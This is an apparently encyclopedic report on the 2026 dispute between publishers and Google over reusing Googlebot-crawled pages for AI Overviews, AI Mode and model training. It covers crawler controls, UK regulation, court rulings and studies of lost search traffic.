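# Publishers' dispute with Google over using its search crawler for AI

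## Search crawling, AI answers and the events of 2026

Google builds its search engine from copies of web pages collected by a program called Googlebot. Since 2024 it has also used those copies to write AI answers, which it usually shows above the links in its search results. Many website owners object to this use. They say they cannot refuse it without giving up their place in ordinary search results, which they rely on to reach readers. Google says its AI answers also send readers to websites, and since June 2026 it has been testing a setting that lets a site opt out of them. The UK's competition regulator, the European Commission, a US federal court and Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large part of the web, all took up the dispute in 2026.

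"Publisher" has a wide meaning in this dispute. The most important definition is in the *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, through which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed rules on Google on 3 June 2026. It defines a publisher as "any party that makes content available on the web", which includes national newspapers, discussion forums, shops and hobbyists with blogs. The footnotes to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the decision that accompanied the notice, cite submissions from the BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian Media Group, but also from Trainline, which sells rail tickets, and Yelp, which hosts reviews of local businesses.

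### How a page gets into search results

A crawler, or bot, is a program that fetches web pages automatically. It starts from a list of addresses, requests each page from the site's server much as a browser would, reads the links on the page and adds any new addresses to its list. It also revisits pages, often on a busy news site and rarely on a site that hardly changes.

Google records what its crawler finds in a search index, a database of which words and subjects occur on which pages, along with facts such as each page's age and the sites that link to it. When someone types a query, Google searches this index rather than the live web, ranks the matching pages and lists their titles with links, usually with a line or two of text from each page (the "snippet"). If Googlebot has never fetched a page, Google has nothing from it to match against the query, and the page can appear as a bare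 link at best.

Site owners have long been able to ask crawlers to stay out by putting a plain text file, robots.txt, at the top level of the site. Each entry names a crawler and lists the parts of the site that the crawler should leave alone. A single slash stands for the whole site. Reputable operators program their crawlers to read the file first and follow it, but as Palmieri and Hufnagel point out in *Google's AI advantage*, a January 2026 article for Cloudflare, robots.txt only expresses a preference. An owner who wants enforcement needs a firewall that recognises the crawler and blocks its requests.

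There is a further limit, and it bears more directly on the quarrel with Google. A basic robots.txt entry tells a named crawler where it may go. It has no place for what the operator may do with the page afterwards. That hardly mattered while one crawler served one purpose. (Google does offer an extra name for use in the file, Google-Extended, with which a site can refuse certain AI uses.)

### What publishers got in return

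A referral is a visit that starts with a click on another service, such as a search engine. The site's software can usually identify where a visitor came from, so publishers know fairly well how many readers Google sends them. Publishers earn money by showing these readers advertisements, and some of the readers subscribe. Neither Google nor the publisher pays the other for the pages or the readers.

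McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*, describe a social contract that held for 30 years, under which most sites let search engines in for free and whoever used the content gave credit with a link. Nobody signed this contract, and that has mattered in court. When Judge Amit Mehta dismissed two suits against Google in September 2026, one of them from the magazine publisher Penske Media, he observed that the claims rested on an "expectation" and not on any agreement with the company, as Rao (2026) reports in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*.

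Publishers have always depended on Google more than Google has depended on any one of them. Google could drop almost any single site without its users noticing, but that site would lose its place in a search engine with about 90 percent of the UK market, according to Palmieri and Hufnagel. They also report that between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many websites using Cloudflare's blocking tool blocked other popular AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, as blocked Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. Cloudflare sells that tool and campaigns for stricter rules on Google, and sites that use it are presumably keener on blocking than most. If even these sites are reluctant to block Googlebot, other sites probably depend on Google at least as much.

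Publishers depend on Google partly because many readers who already know a publication still reach it through Google out of habit. "They type our brand name into the search bar," one publisher told Digiday in July 2026, wondering what would happen to those readers if the site no longer appeared in the results.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries within Google's search results. Google launched them in the United States in May 2024. That October it began extending them to more than a hundred further countries and territories, and put their reach at over 1 billion people a month. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* of 3 June 2026 gives the latest figure, over 2.5 billion monthly users. This figure can include people who did not choose to see the summaries, since they appear without being requested. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been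 a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* mentions that its writer installed a browser extension to hide them.

AI Mode is a conversational form of search that answers questions in AI-written text with links and lets users ask follow-ups. After a trial earlier in the year, Google opened it to users across the United States in May 2025 and completed its worldwide expansion that autumn, when it worked in 40 languages and had over 75 million daily users, according to Search Engine Journal. In May 2026 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users. These figures don't measure growth, because one is daily and the other monthly. Queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as those in ordinary search, Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*.

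Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors in July that Google had recently joined the two features in "one seamless Search experience". By November, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) was describing AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search as becoming a single product. This is awkward for publishers that want their sites to appear in search but not in AI answers, because that requires a distinction between the two that Google's designers are removing.

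### Grounding and training

A publisher's page can end up in an AI answer by two routes. One is grounding, in which the system retrieves pages relevant to the user's question and gives their text to the model, which draws on them to write an answer. Grounding does not change the model itself. An answer can therefore use an article published hours earlier, and the system can link to the pages it retrieved.

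Training happens before anyone asks a question. The developer runs the model over a large amount of collected text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts such text well. Later adjustment on smaller collections is called fine-tuning. The model contains no record of which page contributed what, so it usually has no source to link to.

A publisher who withdraws from grounding disappears from new answers once the change takes effect, but content already used for training stays in the model. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, which count fine-tuning as training, state that Google need not remove publishers' content already added to the models behind its AI search features. The regulator also distinguishes AI inside Google Search, meaning AI Overviews and AI Mode, from Google's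 AI products elsewhere, such as the Gemini assistant. Pages that Googlebot collected for search can be used for grounding and training in both categories, so publishers have four uses to worry about besides search results.

### The complaint and Google's answer

Publishers say that Google has tied search crawling to AI use, a combination they would never have accepted. Palmieri and Hufnagel quote with approval the CMA's view that publishers have "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl their pages for search, because of its market power, and Google then uses the same pages in its AI. Publishers say the AI answers send them few visits or none and compete with the articles they draw on. Willms, a news search editor, described the change of mood to the Columbia Journalism Review: "Google is not a partner but a competitor." Google has little reason to pay for material it already gets free,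 while rival AI companies are blocked from more and more sites. Publishers also say that they cannot see how Google uses their work and that it often gives them too little credit.

Google disputes that AI answers keep readers away from websites. The company said in a June statement that people search more often and are more satisfied when they have the AI features, that they ask "entirely new kinds of questions", and that this gives publishers new chances to reach them. It points to the links it has added inside the answers, previews of the linked sites, and a feature that lets people pick the sources they want to see more prominently. Pichai said in July that AI features in Search were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week". Google also says that it has long given sites controls, and that the new opt-out will not lower a site's ranking in the rest of search. But a site that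 opts out will get no visits from the AI features.

The two accounts could both be partly true. Even with more searching and billions of weekly clicks, a given newspaper can get fewer visits if each search produces fewer clicks than it used to or if the clicks go to other sites. Pichai did not say how many AI answers it takes to produce those clicks, or how many clicks the same searches would have produced without AI answers. Publishers have been asking for such figures, and the UK rules require Google to supply some of them.

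### Timeline, January to November 2026

In 2026, while regulators and courts were dealing with Google, Cloudflare reported that automated requests now outnumbered human ones.

- 28 January: The CMA opened a consultation on rules for Google's use of publishers' pages in AI.
- 18 March: Google replied that it was developing a way for sites to opt out of AI features in Search specifically, as the Competition and Markets Authority later noted.
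- 19 May: Google announced a further round of AI in Search, including agents.
- 3 June: The CMA imposed its requirement on Google, with most of it to take effect after six months and control over individual pages after nine.
- 3 June: Google began testing an opt-out with some UK site owners in Search Console, its dashboard for people who run websites.
- 2 July: Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare's AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot*, reported that Cloudflare would sort AI crawlers into Search, Agent and Training, with defaults from 15 September that could shut Googlebot out of sites refusing training.
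- 21 July: The Wall Street Journal reported that USA Today, Politico, The Economist, People Inc., Reuters and Reddit were weighing whether to go on working with Google, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.
- 21 July: Google was extending the Search Console opt-out to selected site owners and had published instructions for it, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI*.
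- 23 August: Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, described new Cloudflare controls, among them a tool that rewrites a site's robots.txt to match the owner's settings.
- 26 August: Montti (2026), in *Judge In Penske Vs Google Says AI Situation "Seems Really Unfair"*, reported that remark from the hearing in Penske Media's suit.
- 28 August: Publishers' answers fell due on a European Commission questionnaire about Google's opt-out, the subject of Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (2026).
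- 15 September: Cloudflare gave sites a way to refuse AI training and stay in search, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft that it set out in Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026).
- 27 September: Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reported that the July plan to block Googlebot on such sites was dead.
- 30 September: Judge Mehta dismissed the suits of Penske Media and the education company Chegg, whose claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", a phrase that Abu-Fadel (2026) quotes in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*.
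- 8 October: Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Should Publishers Block Google's AI From Using Their Content?*, was still presenting the Search Console opt-out to publishers as new.
- 10 November: Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, reported that some publishers would not try the opt-out until they had seen the click data that Google owed UK publishers by 3 December.

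## How one crawl supplies search results, AI answers and model training

When Googlebot crawls a newspaper article, Google can use that one copy to list the article in search results, draw on it for an AI Overview and train a model. The newspaper has some say over each use, but its server is involved only when Googlebot requests the page. After that, the newspaper relies on Google to follow its instructions.

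### One article's path through Google

Googlebot finds the article through a link on the newspaper's front page and requests it. Google uses the same crawling system for many products. Its *Changelog* (2026), a record of edits to its crawling documentation, lists Shopping, News, Gemini and AdSense as well as Search.

The newspaper can refuse at this point by disallowing Googlebot in robots.txt or, for certainty, by blocking it with a firewall. A change to robots.txt can take up to 24 hours to register because Google generally works from a saved copy for that long, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*. Refusing Googlebot keeps the article's text out of AI Overviews, but it harms a newspaper more than any other control because it also keeps the article out of ordinary results, apart from the occasional bare link.

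If the newspaper lets Googlebot in, Google stores the article in its index. A noindex tag, an instruction in the page's code, makes Google leave the page out of Search. Googlebot has to fetch the page to find the tag, so the tag works only if the site's robots.txt file doesn't block the page. The newspaper loses as much by using the tag on a news article as by blocking Googlebot, but only for that page.

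When someone searches for the pool by name, Google ranks the article against other pages and shows its headline with a snippet. The same ranking helps determine what goes into the AI answers. Google explains in its current guide for site owners that, for grounding, it uses its core ranking systems to retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages from the search index, then goes through those pages for specific information. The model also generates its own queries. If a reader asks where to swim once the pool has closed, Google may run several related searches at once, perhaps for other pools nearby or their prices. This process, which Google calls query fan-out, means the article can contribute to an answer to a question that its headline doesn't match.

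Google takes the pages from its index, so it doesn't need to visit the newspaper's site again when a reader asks a question, and the newspaper's firewall has no second request to block. The server's log shows Googlebot's visit but not what Google did with the pages afterward.

To appear in an AI Overview, a page must be in the index, be eligible for a snippet and, since June 2026, belong to a site that has not used the Search Console opt-out. The newspaper can therefore withdraw from grounding without leaving Search by using the opt-out or by forbidding snippets. Either way, it loses the links and visits that come from AI answers, and forbidding snippets also removes the text under its ordinary listings. Every site owner worldwide has had the opt-out setting since about 1 September, according to *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026).

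Google can use the crawled page for training months later, which again leaves no record on the newspaper's server. The newspaper can opt out of training through Google-Extended, which has no effect on search results but hasn't always covered every model that Google trains.

None of the AI controls stops Google from using a site's content to help its systems understand the language of queries and web pages. Google says in *Search generative AI control*, the help page for the Search Console opt-out, that content from a site that opts out may still serve this purpose. A search engine needs something like this to work out that "baths" and "swimming pool" can mean the same thing. Only Google knows exactly where the boundary lies between this use and the training of its AI answers.

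### Hiding the snippet

Until June 2026, a site that wanted to stay in Google's search results but out of its AI answers had to use preview controls that Google had built for ordinary snippets. The nosnippet tag blocks Google from showing any text from the page, max-snippet limits the number of characters shown, and data-nosnippet excludes particular passages. An earlier version of Google's guide *AI features and your website* listed these controls and noindex as the ways to limit what Search shows from a page, including in AI features.

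The preview controls apply to AI Overviews and ordinary listings alike. GSQi, a search consultancy, calls nosnippet a "big hammer". The listing keeps its title but loses the text beneath, looks awkward and will probably attract fewer clicks, though this is a practitioner's estimate rather than a measurement. A newspaper would understandably hesitate to show a bare headline among rival listings that each have two lines of description.

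The more selective controls have the same flaw, but it affects only the text they leave available. If the newspaper uses data-nosnippet to withhold everything except a news story's opening paragraph, which usually contains the main news, Google can show that paragraph under the headline and also use it in an AI Overview.

Preview controls are also slow to take effect. Google has to crawl a page again before it applies a new tag, which it says can take several days to several months, though a site owner can request an earlier crawl.

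### The options Google considered in 2024

Google had thought about offering publishers more than this. A set of its internal slides became public as exhibit PXR0026 in the US government's case against Google's monopoly in search. The slides, Google's *Search (incl SGE) Publisher Controls* (2024), date from 12 April, a month before AI Overviews launched in the United States. (SGE stands for Search Generative Experience, Google's name for its AI answers while it was testing them.) Chetna Bindra, a director of product management at Google, prepared them, according to Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists. They set out six options:

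1. Add no controls. Publishers who disliked the existing ones could leave the index.
2. Add no controls, but tell publishers that nosnippet limits grounding as well as display.
3. Let publishers exclude parts of a page from indexing, training and display.
4. Let publishers stay out of features that answer a query directly, while keeping their ranking and ordinary snippets.
5. Let publishers keep their content from appearing in AI answers, while Google goes on training on it.
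6. Let publishers refuse grounding for AI answers separately from training.

The slides labelled the first option "likely unstable" and the sixth a "hard red line", Press Gazette reports.

The slides recommended adopting at least option 2 as a holding position. Google would "silently" update its documentation to make clear that nosnippet did more than hide text. It would not tell publishers that the tag opted them out of training, because that would bring up the difference between training Gemini and training the AI in Search. The slides also advised against mentioning grounding, which was "evolving into a space for monetization", though a note written after a meeting allowed some flexibility.

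The remark about monetization could mean that Google expected to charge for grounding, as it does when it sells the service to developers, or that it expected to pay publishers for it. Either way, an explicit right to refuse would have given publishers something to bargain with.

The slide only recommended option 2, but Google's actions over the next two years match it. Google added no separate control for AI answers. When the CMA opened its consultation in January 2026, Google replied with *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, which listed robots.txt, the older preview controls, which "also apply to AI Overviews", and Google-Extended, and said the company was exploring a specific opt-out. The opt-out that Google began testing in June stops grounding in AI answers but does not affect training, which is very close to what the slides had called a hard red line. Google therefore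 probably had reasons other than technical impossibility for objecting to such a control in 2024.

### What Google-Extended stops

Publishers have had a separate control over training since 28 September 2023, when *An update on web publisher controls* (Romain, 2023) announced Google-Extended. OpenAI had published the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, the month before so that sites could block it. A firewall can block GPTBot because it is a crawler, whereas Google-Extended is only a name to list in robots.txt. Googlebot and Google's other crawlers still fetch the pages, and Google checks the robots.txt entry to determine what it may do with the copies.

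A newspaper that wants to stay in search and refuse Google-Extended would write:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

On most sites the first two lines are optional, because a crawler may go wherever robots.txt does not forbid it. They matter if the file also bans crawlers in general, since Google follows only the entry that matches its crawler most closely. The newspaper can also replace the single slash with a folder name, for instance to withhold this week's news from Gemini but leave its archive open.

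According to Rijo, Google's documentation in September 2026 gave the entry two effects. It stops:

- the training of future Gemini models for the Gemini apps and for Vertex AI, the Google Cloud platform through which developers use Gemini
- grounding in the Gemini apps and in the search-grounding service that Google offers on Vertex AI

It leaves untouched:

- Googlebot's visits, and the article's place, rank and snippet in Search
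- grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode
- models that Google has already trained on the article

In October 2024 the Financial Times told a House of Lords committee that Google-Extended applied only to training, and that Google still supplied opted-out articles to language models as they answered questions (grounding). Google disputed this the next month in a letter to the committee, *Response to Financial Times letter of 18th October* (2024). In April 2025 Google rewrote its documentation to name grounding as well as training. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation* attributes the rewrite to feedback from publishers.

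Google says that blocking Google-Extended does not hurt a site in search, but it does affect the site's presence in Gemini. Google-Extended covers both training and grounding for Gemini, so a newspaper that refuses to help train the model also loses its links in the Gemini app. John Mueller, who speaks for Google to website owners, presented those links as an inducement in October 2026, writing that sites that allow Google-Extended can receive clicks from Gemini's answers. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that he was announcing Google's support for a shared training signal, planned for 2027, which Google will treat as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site specifies otherwise.

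### Can a publisher refuse training and stay in search?

Critics of Google often claim that nobody can refuse AI training without leaving its search engine. Pixel Envy's *Publisher Opt-Outs Affected Half of Google’s A.I. Training* makes a more careful claim, that publishers who want to appear in Google Search have to accept some AI training. Google disputes this. A Google executive named Carter told Press Gazette that publishers "can remain on search and yet still opt out" of training. In evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Google wrote that any web publisher could use Google-Extended "to opt out of model training".

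Google's statements were true of how its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, trained Gemini, but they left out what happened to the model afterwards. Eli Collins, a vice-president at DeepMind, testified in the search monopoly case on 2 May 2025 that the opt-out covered DeepMind's work and that other parts of the company could train the models further for their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025). Diana Aguilar, a lawyer for the Department of Justice, asked whether the search organisation, once it had Gemini, could train on data that publishers had opted out of training. Collins answered, "Correct — for use in search," according to the Deccan Herald's version of the report.

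So blocking Google-Extended would have kept the swimming-pool article out of Gemini's training at DeepMind, but Google's search engineers could still have trained the finished model on the article before using the model in AI Overviews. Google did do such further training in some form. Haynes, summarising a document from the case, mentions MAGIT, a version of Gemini that Google fine-tuned for AI Overviews.

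Collins confirmed what the search organisation was able to do, but the answer Bloomberg quotes does not establish whether Google used any of the opted-out data for search, or how much. The Decoder, a news site about AI, went further and concluded that Google was using this data elsewhere in the company, which may well be right.

Another document that the government's lawyers showed Collins is evidence that DeepMind took the opt-outs seriously. The Decoder reports that the document, from summer 2024, listed 160 billion tokens (short fragments of text) intended for training, and that Google had removed 80 billion of them because publishers had opted out. Large models of that period were trained on trillions of tokens, so the list probably covered one collection rather than all of Gemini's training data. Half is still a surprisingly large share, since only 13.6 percent of the top 1,000 websites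 refused Google-Extended that year, according to a count by the company Originality.ai that Rijo cites. Either the sites that refused had far more text than the rest, or Google had drawn this collection largely from publishers.

Google's position has changed since Collins testified. By July 2026, Google was telling site owners on the help page for the Search Console opt-out to use Google-Extended if they wanted to limit training of the models that write its AI answers. In June 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority had brought this under regulation. It expects Google to change Google-Extended as needed so that pages withheld through it are not used to train or fine-tune Search's AI features.

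According to PPC Land, Google told the regulator that it could build on its existing control, Google-Extended, and did not expect to need another. It still had to make Google-Extended cover fine-tuning. That requirement fits what Collins had described, since the search organisation would fine-tune a model it received from DeepMind. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply.

Google was slower to update its documentation. In September the description of Google-Extended still mentioned only the Gemini apps and Vertex AI. On 24 November Google gave the control its own page, noting in the changelog that this was "to better explain" what it covers. In early December Google was still telling site owners in its general guide that the AI models in Search learn patterns from "publicly accessible, crawlable content", without mentioning an exception alongside.

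The UK rules apply only to AI output that Google shows to people in the UK, although Google-Extended works worldwide. The Competition and Markets Authority expects Google not to knowingly pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it considers it reasonable for Google to take the same pages from an open-source dataset whose makers obtained them legally. Google could therefore still train on the swimming-pool article if such a dataset includes it.

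Since 2023, publishers have been able to refuse Gemini training and stay in search. In May 2025 they still could not refuse training by Google's search organisation, but Google now offers Google-Extended for that as well. The common claim that publishers must leave search to refuse AI training was therefore always too broad and is now out of date. Publishers cannot check whether Google honours a refusal, because they have no way to inspect its training data.

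The claim was more accurate for AI answers than for training. Before Google introduced the Search Console opt-out, a site could keep its text out of AI Overviews only by giving up its snippets or its place in the search results.

### How much more Googlebot sees

In January 2026 Palmieri and Hufnagel also published figures on how much more of the web Googlebot reaches than rival crawlers, which publishers are more willing to block. Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers, used the figures to argue that Google should run separate crawlers for search and AI.

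Cloudflare sampled the web addresses on its network over two months and counted how many different ones each crawler had successfully fetched. Googlebot had fetched about 8 percent of the sample. The second column below gives Cloudflare's ratios of Googlebot's count to each crawler's, and the third gives each crawler's approximate share, calculated by dividing 8 percent by the ratio.

| Crawler and operator | Googlebot's reach as a multiple of this crawler's | Approximate share of sampled addresses |
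|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 1.70 | 4.7% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 1.76 | 4.5% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent (Meta) | 2.99 | 2.7% |
| Bingbot (Microsoft) | 3.26 | 2.5% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 5.09 | 1.6% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 14.87 | 0.5% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 23.73 | 0.3% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 167 | 0.05% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 714 | 0.01% |
| archive.org_bot (Internet Archive) | 1,802 | 0.004% |

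Blocking can explain only part of Googlebot's lead. A crawler's reach also depends on how much its operator wants to collect and can afford to. Googlebot reached 1,800 times as many pages as the Internet Archive's crawler, but the Archive is a non-profit library, and publishers' firewalls are unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. Bingbot brings readers from a search engine, as Googlebot does, yet it reached fewer pages than ClaudeBot or GPTBot, which send publishers far fewer readers. The gap is modest for a company that crawls on a large scale. ClaudeBot fetched nearly 60 percent as many addresses as Googlebot, even though many more sites try to keep it out.

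Counting addresses may also understate Google's advantage, because it gives a discontinued product page the same weight as a six-month newspaper investigation. If the sites that block AI crawlers are mostly those with the most valuable text, the missing pages matter more than the same number of average pages. The table also doesn't show how much of the web each company has crawled in total, because it compares individual crawlers. OpenAI runs others besides GPTBot, and Palmieri and Hufnagel count nearly 20 at Google besides Googlebot.

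Almost no website in Cloudflare's data disallows Googlebot completely in robots.txt. Partial bans are more common, but they often cover pages that nobody needs to find through a search engine, such as login pages. The firewall figures, with their ratio of nearly seven to one, also suggest that websites avoid blocking Googlebot.

Sites don't block Googlebot because they depend on visitors from search. That dependence less easily explains why they have also been slower to refuse Google-Extended, since refusing it is supposed to have no effect on search. Rijo cites Reuters Institute figures showing that at the end of 2023, 24 percent of the most popular news sites in ten countries blocked Google's AI collection and 48 percent blocked OpenAI's. The share refusing Google ranged from 60 percent in Germany to 7 percent in Poland and Spain. In December 2025 BuzzStream, a software company, looked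 at 100 leading British and American news sites and found that 46 percent refused Google-Extended and 62 percent refused GPTBot. American publishers were twice as likely as British ones to refuse Google-Extended.

Some sites want to be in Gemini. Rijo reports that a Cloudflare snapshot from 31 August 2026 contained 572 rules refusing Google-Extended and 267 expressly allowing it. Other sites may not trust Google's assurance about rankings. Carter was addressing that fear in the remark to Press Gazette.

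There is some evidence that blocking AI crawlers reduces publishers' traffic. Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers and Ron Berman of Wharton found that news publishers lost about 7 percent of their weekly visits within six weeks of blocking them, according to Rijo. Zhao and Berman counted Google-Extended among the crawlers, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of blocking it alone.

A publisher may also conclude that blocking Google-Extended achieves too little. BuzzStream found that 92.3 percent of the top news sites that blocked it still appeared as sources in AI answers. The answers came from AI Overviews, AI Mode and ChatGPT. Google-Extended does not keep pages out of the first two, and ChatGPT belongs to another company, so the finding is not evidence that Google ignored the blocks. Palmieri and Hufnagel report complaints from Cloudflare's customers that Google-Extended and nosnippet had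 not prevented uses of their content that they could not control. Some of those customers may have expected Google-Extended to keep their pages out of AI Overviews, which it was never designed to do.

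## What AI answers do to publishers' visits and income

In September 2025 Judge Mehta declined to require Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI products. He wrote that the court had heard "no testimony from a single publisher" on the subject (quoted in Radsch, *No Cure Without Evidence?*, 2026). Researchers have since produced better evidence than a publisher's own accounts could have provided. In the strongest study so far, an AI Overview reduced clicks to outside websites by about 40 percent on the searches where it appeared. A particular publisher may lose much less than that, or more. The studies measure clicks, not income, so any figure for lost income is an estimate.

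### Why the effect is hard to measure

A publisher that sees fewer readers coming from Google than last year cannot tell how many Google would have sent without AI answers.

One way to measure how AI Overviews affect visits to publishers' sites is to compare searches that show an Overview with searches that don't. But Google shows Overviews more often for long queries and questions, and someone who asks when the clocks go back might not have clicked on a link even without one.

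Other changes can also distort a comparison of visits before and after a launch. Interest in the news varies, and newspapers get more readers in an election year than in the year after. Google revises its ranking several times a year, so a site can fall in the results in the same month that AI answers spread. Some people have also started using other services to search. According to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

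### An experiment that hid the AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided these problems by randomly assigning who saw the AI answers. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap, while 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95 percent of both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. The extension sent the other 295 to AI Mode.

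Google produced an AI Overview for about 42 percent of searches, which the extension recorded even when it hid the overview. On those searches, people who saw the overview made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, including clicks on links inside the overview, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't see it. 72 percent of these searches led to no outside click when the overview was shown, compared with 54 percent when it was hidden. On the remaining searches, where there was no overview to hide, the two groups behaved almost identically.

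That is a reduction of 38 percent, which became 39.8 percent in a version that PPC Land dates to 17 June.

The experiment also gives some idea of how accurate simpler comparisons are. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an AI Overview drew an average of 0.38 clicks, 40 percent fewer than the 0.63 for searches without one. Agarwal and Sen found nearly the same effect by randomising. In this sample, at least, the difference between the two kinds of query hardly affected the result, which makes observational studies easier to trust.

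Across all searches, with or without an overview, people averaged 0.52 clicks per search when Google worked as usual and 0.64 when the extension hid the overviews. AI Overviews therefore reduced these users' clicks to websites by about 19 percent. The overall loss will grow if Google shows overviews on more searches.

Nearly all the loss came from searches where the overview appeared at the top of the page, which happened more than 80 percent of the time. In that position, it cut clicks on the first ordinary result from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Overviews further down had no detectable effect. But Google chooses the position and may put the overview lower on searches where people want to visit a site anyway, so moving every overview down might not bring back all the clicks.

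The study lasted only two weeks, and its participants were paid volunteers using desktop computers. People on phones may behave differently. The average also covers clicks to all kinds of websites, including shops, so it may not hold for newspapers.

People sent to AI Mode clicked even less, 0.36 times per search, although Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search. Many participants in this group uninstalled the extension or bypassed it, and those who stayed presumably minded AI Mode least, so the result is at most suggestive.

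### Wikipedia, Reddit and the French launch

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses the launch of Google's AI Overviews to measure their effect on visits to Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. About 40 percent of the English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while the German and French editions have mostly European readers. The paper compares visits from search engines to the same article in two languages, using data published by Wikipedia's parent foundation. It covers some 500,000 English–German pairs and 531,000 English–French pairs from December 2023 to December 2024.

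In the German comparison, average monthly search visits to an English article fell 15.7 percent after AI Overviews launched, from 4,222 to 3,559. But visits to the German versions also fell 10.8 percent, from 624 to 557, and AI Overviews can't explain that. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore attribute only the extra fall in English to AI Overviews. They estimate it at 5.45 percent, about a third of the total English fall, or 4.82 percent when they use French articles instead.

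The study estimates the loss at about 100 million visits a month. Some papers still cite an estimate of around 15 percent from an earlier version.

The effect on people who saw an overview was probably larger than 5 percent, because most readers of the English edition live outside the United States and many American searches produced no overview. If the whole loss came from American readers, it would be 12 to 14 percent of their visits. That is probably too high for Americans as a group, since Google brought the feature to other countries later in the year. The estimate would also include losses from anything else that turned readers away from the English edition of Wikipedia, but not the German or French ones, after May 2024. Google disputes the study's measure of referrals, as Southern reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026).

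Reddit seems to have gained from Google's AI answers. These answers don't draw on communities with adult content, so *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) uses those communities as a comparison group, and reports a 12 percent rise in comments elsewhere on Reddit after AI Overviews arrived. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that Reddit seldom ranks at the top of ordinary results but is among the sites that AI Overviews link to most. An AI answer can therefore make such a site more prominent. Communities where people share personal experience gained more than others at first, but that advantage largely vanished after AI Mode's wider release in August 2025. Comments measure participation, and Reddit's visits may have changed by a different amount.

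France offers a more recent test, because Google launched both AI features there only on 22 July 2026. Ahrefs, which sells search data, compared 963 sites over the 28 days before the launch and the nine days after it. Fernandez (2026) reports in *AI Overviews* that the median site lost 8.8 percent of its clicks. Its click-through rate, the share of appearances in search results that lead to a click, fell by 5.7 percent. Among sites where more than a fifth of queries produced an AI Overview, the median click-through rate fell by 23.1 percent.

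This is the pattern to expect if AI Overviews were responsible. But the nine days were at the end of July, when many French people are on holiday, so clicks might have dropped anyway. The click-through rate is a better guide because it depends less on how many people are searching.

The effect on French news sites is less clear. Smyrnaios (2026), in *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?*, tracked visits to seven French and six British general news sites using estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. British readers already had AI answers before the launch in France, so if the launch had hurt the French sites badly, their visits should have fallen faster than those of the British sites. Smyrnaios found no sign of this, as visits fell steeply in both countries. Fernandez reports that French general news sites had about 22 percent fewer visits in September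 2026 than a year before, and Smyrnaios's comparison suggests that much of that drop has causes other than the launch. However, a comparison of only thirteen sites could easily miss a moderate effect.

Le Monde said in September that its audience had not dropped since the launch of AI Overviews (Southern, 2026, *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far*). The newspaper's app traffic and subscriptions have been growing, and readers who open the app don't go through Google.

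### What people did when nobody intervened

The Pew Research Center recorded the ordinary browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025, using a panel recruited to represent the country. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that 18 percent of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

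The difference remained when the researchers allowed for query length and phrasing and for each person's habits. They make no claim about cause, since the searches may have differed in other ways. They collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, weeks after some of the searches, so they must have sometimes misjudged whether a page had an overview. Random mistakes of that kind would normally make the difference look smaller than it was.

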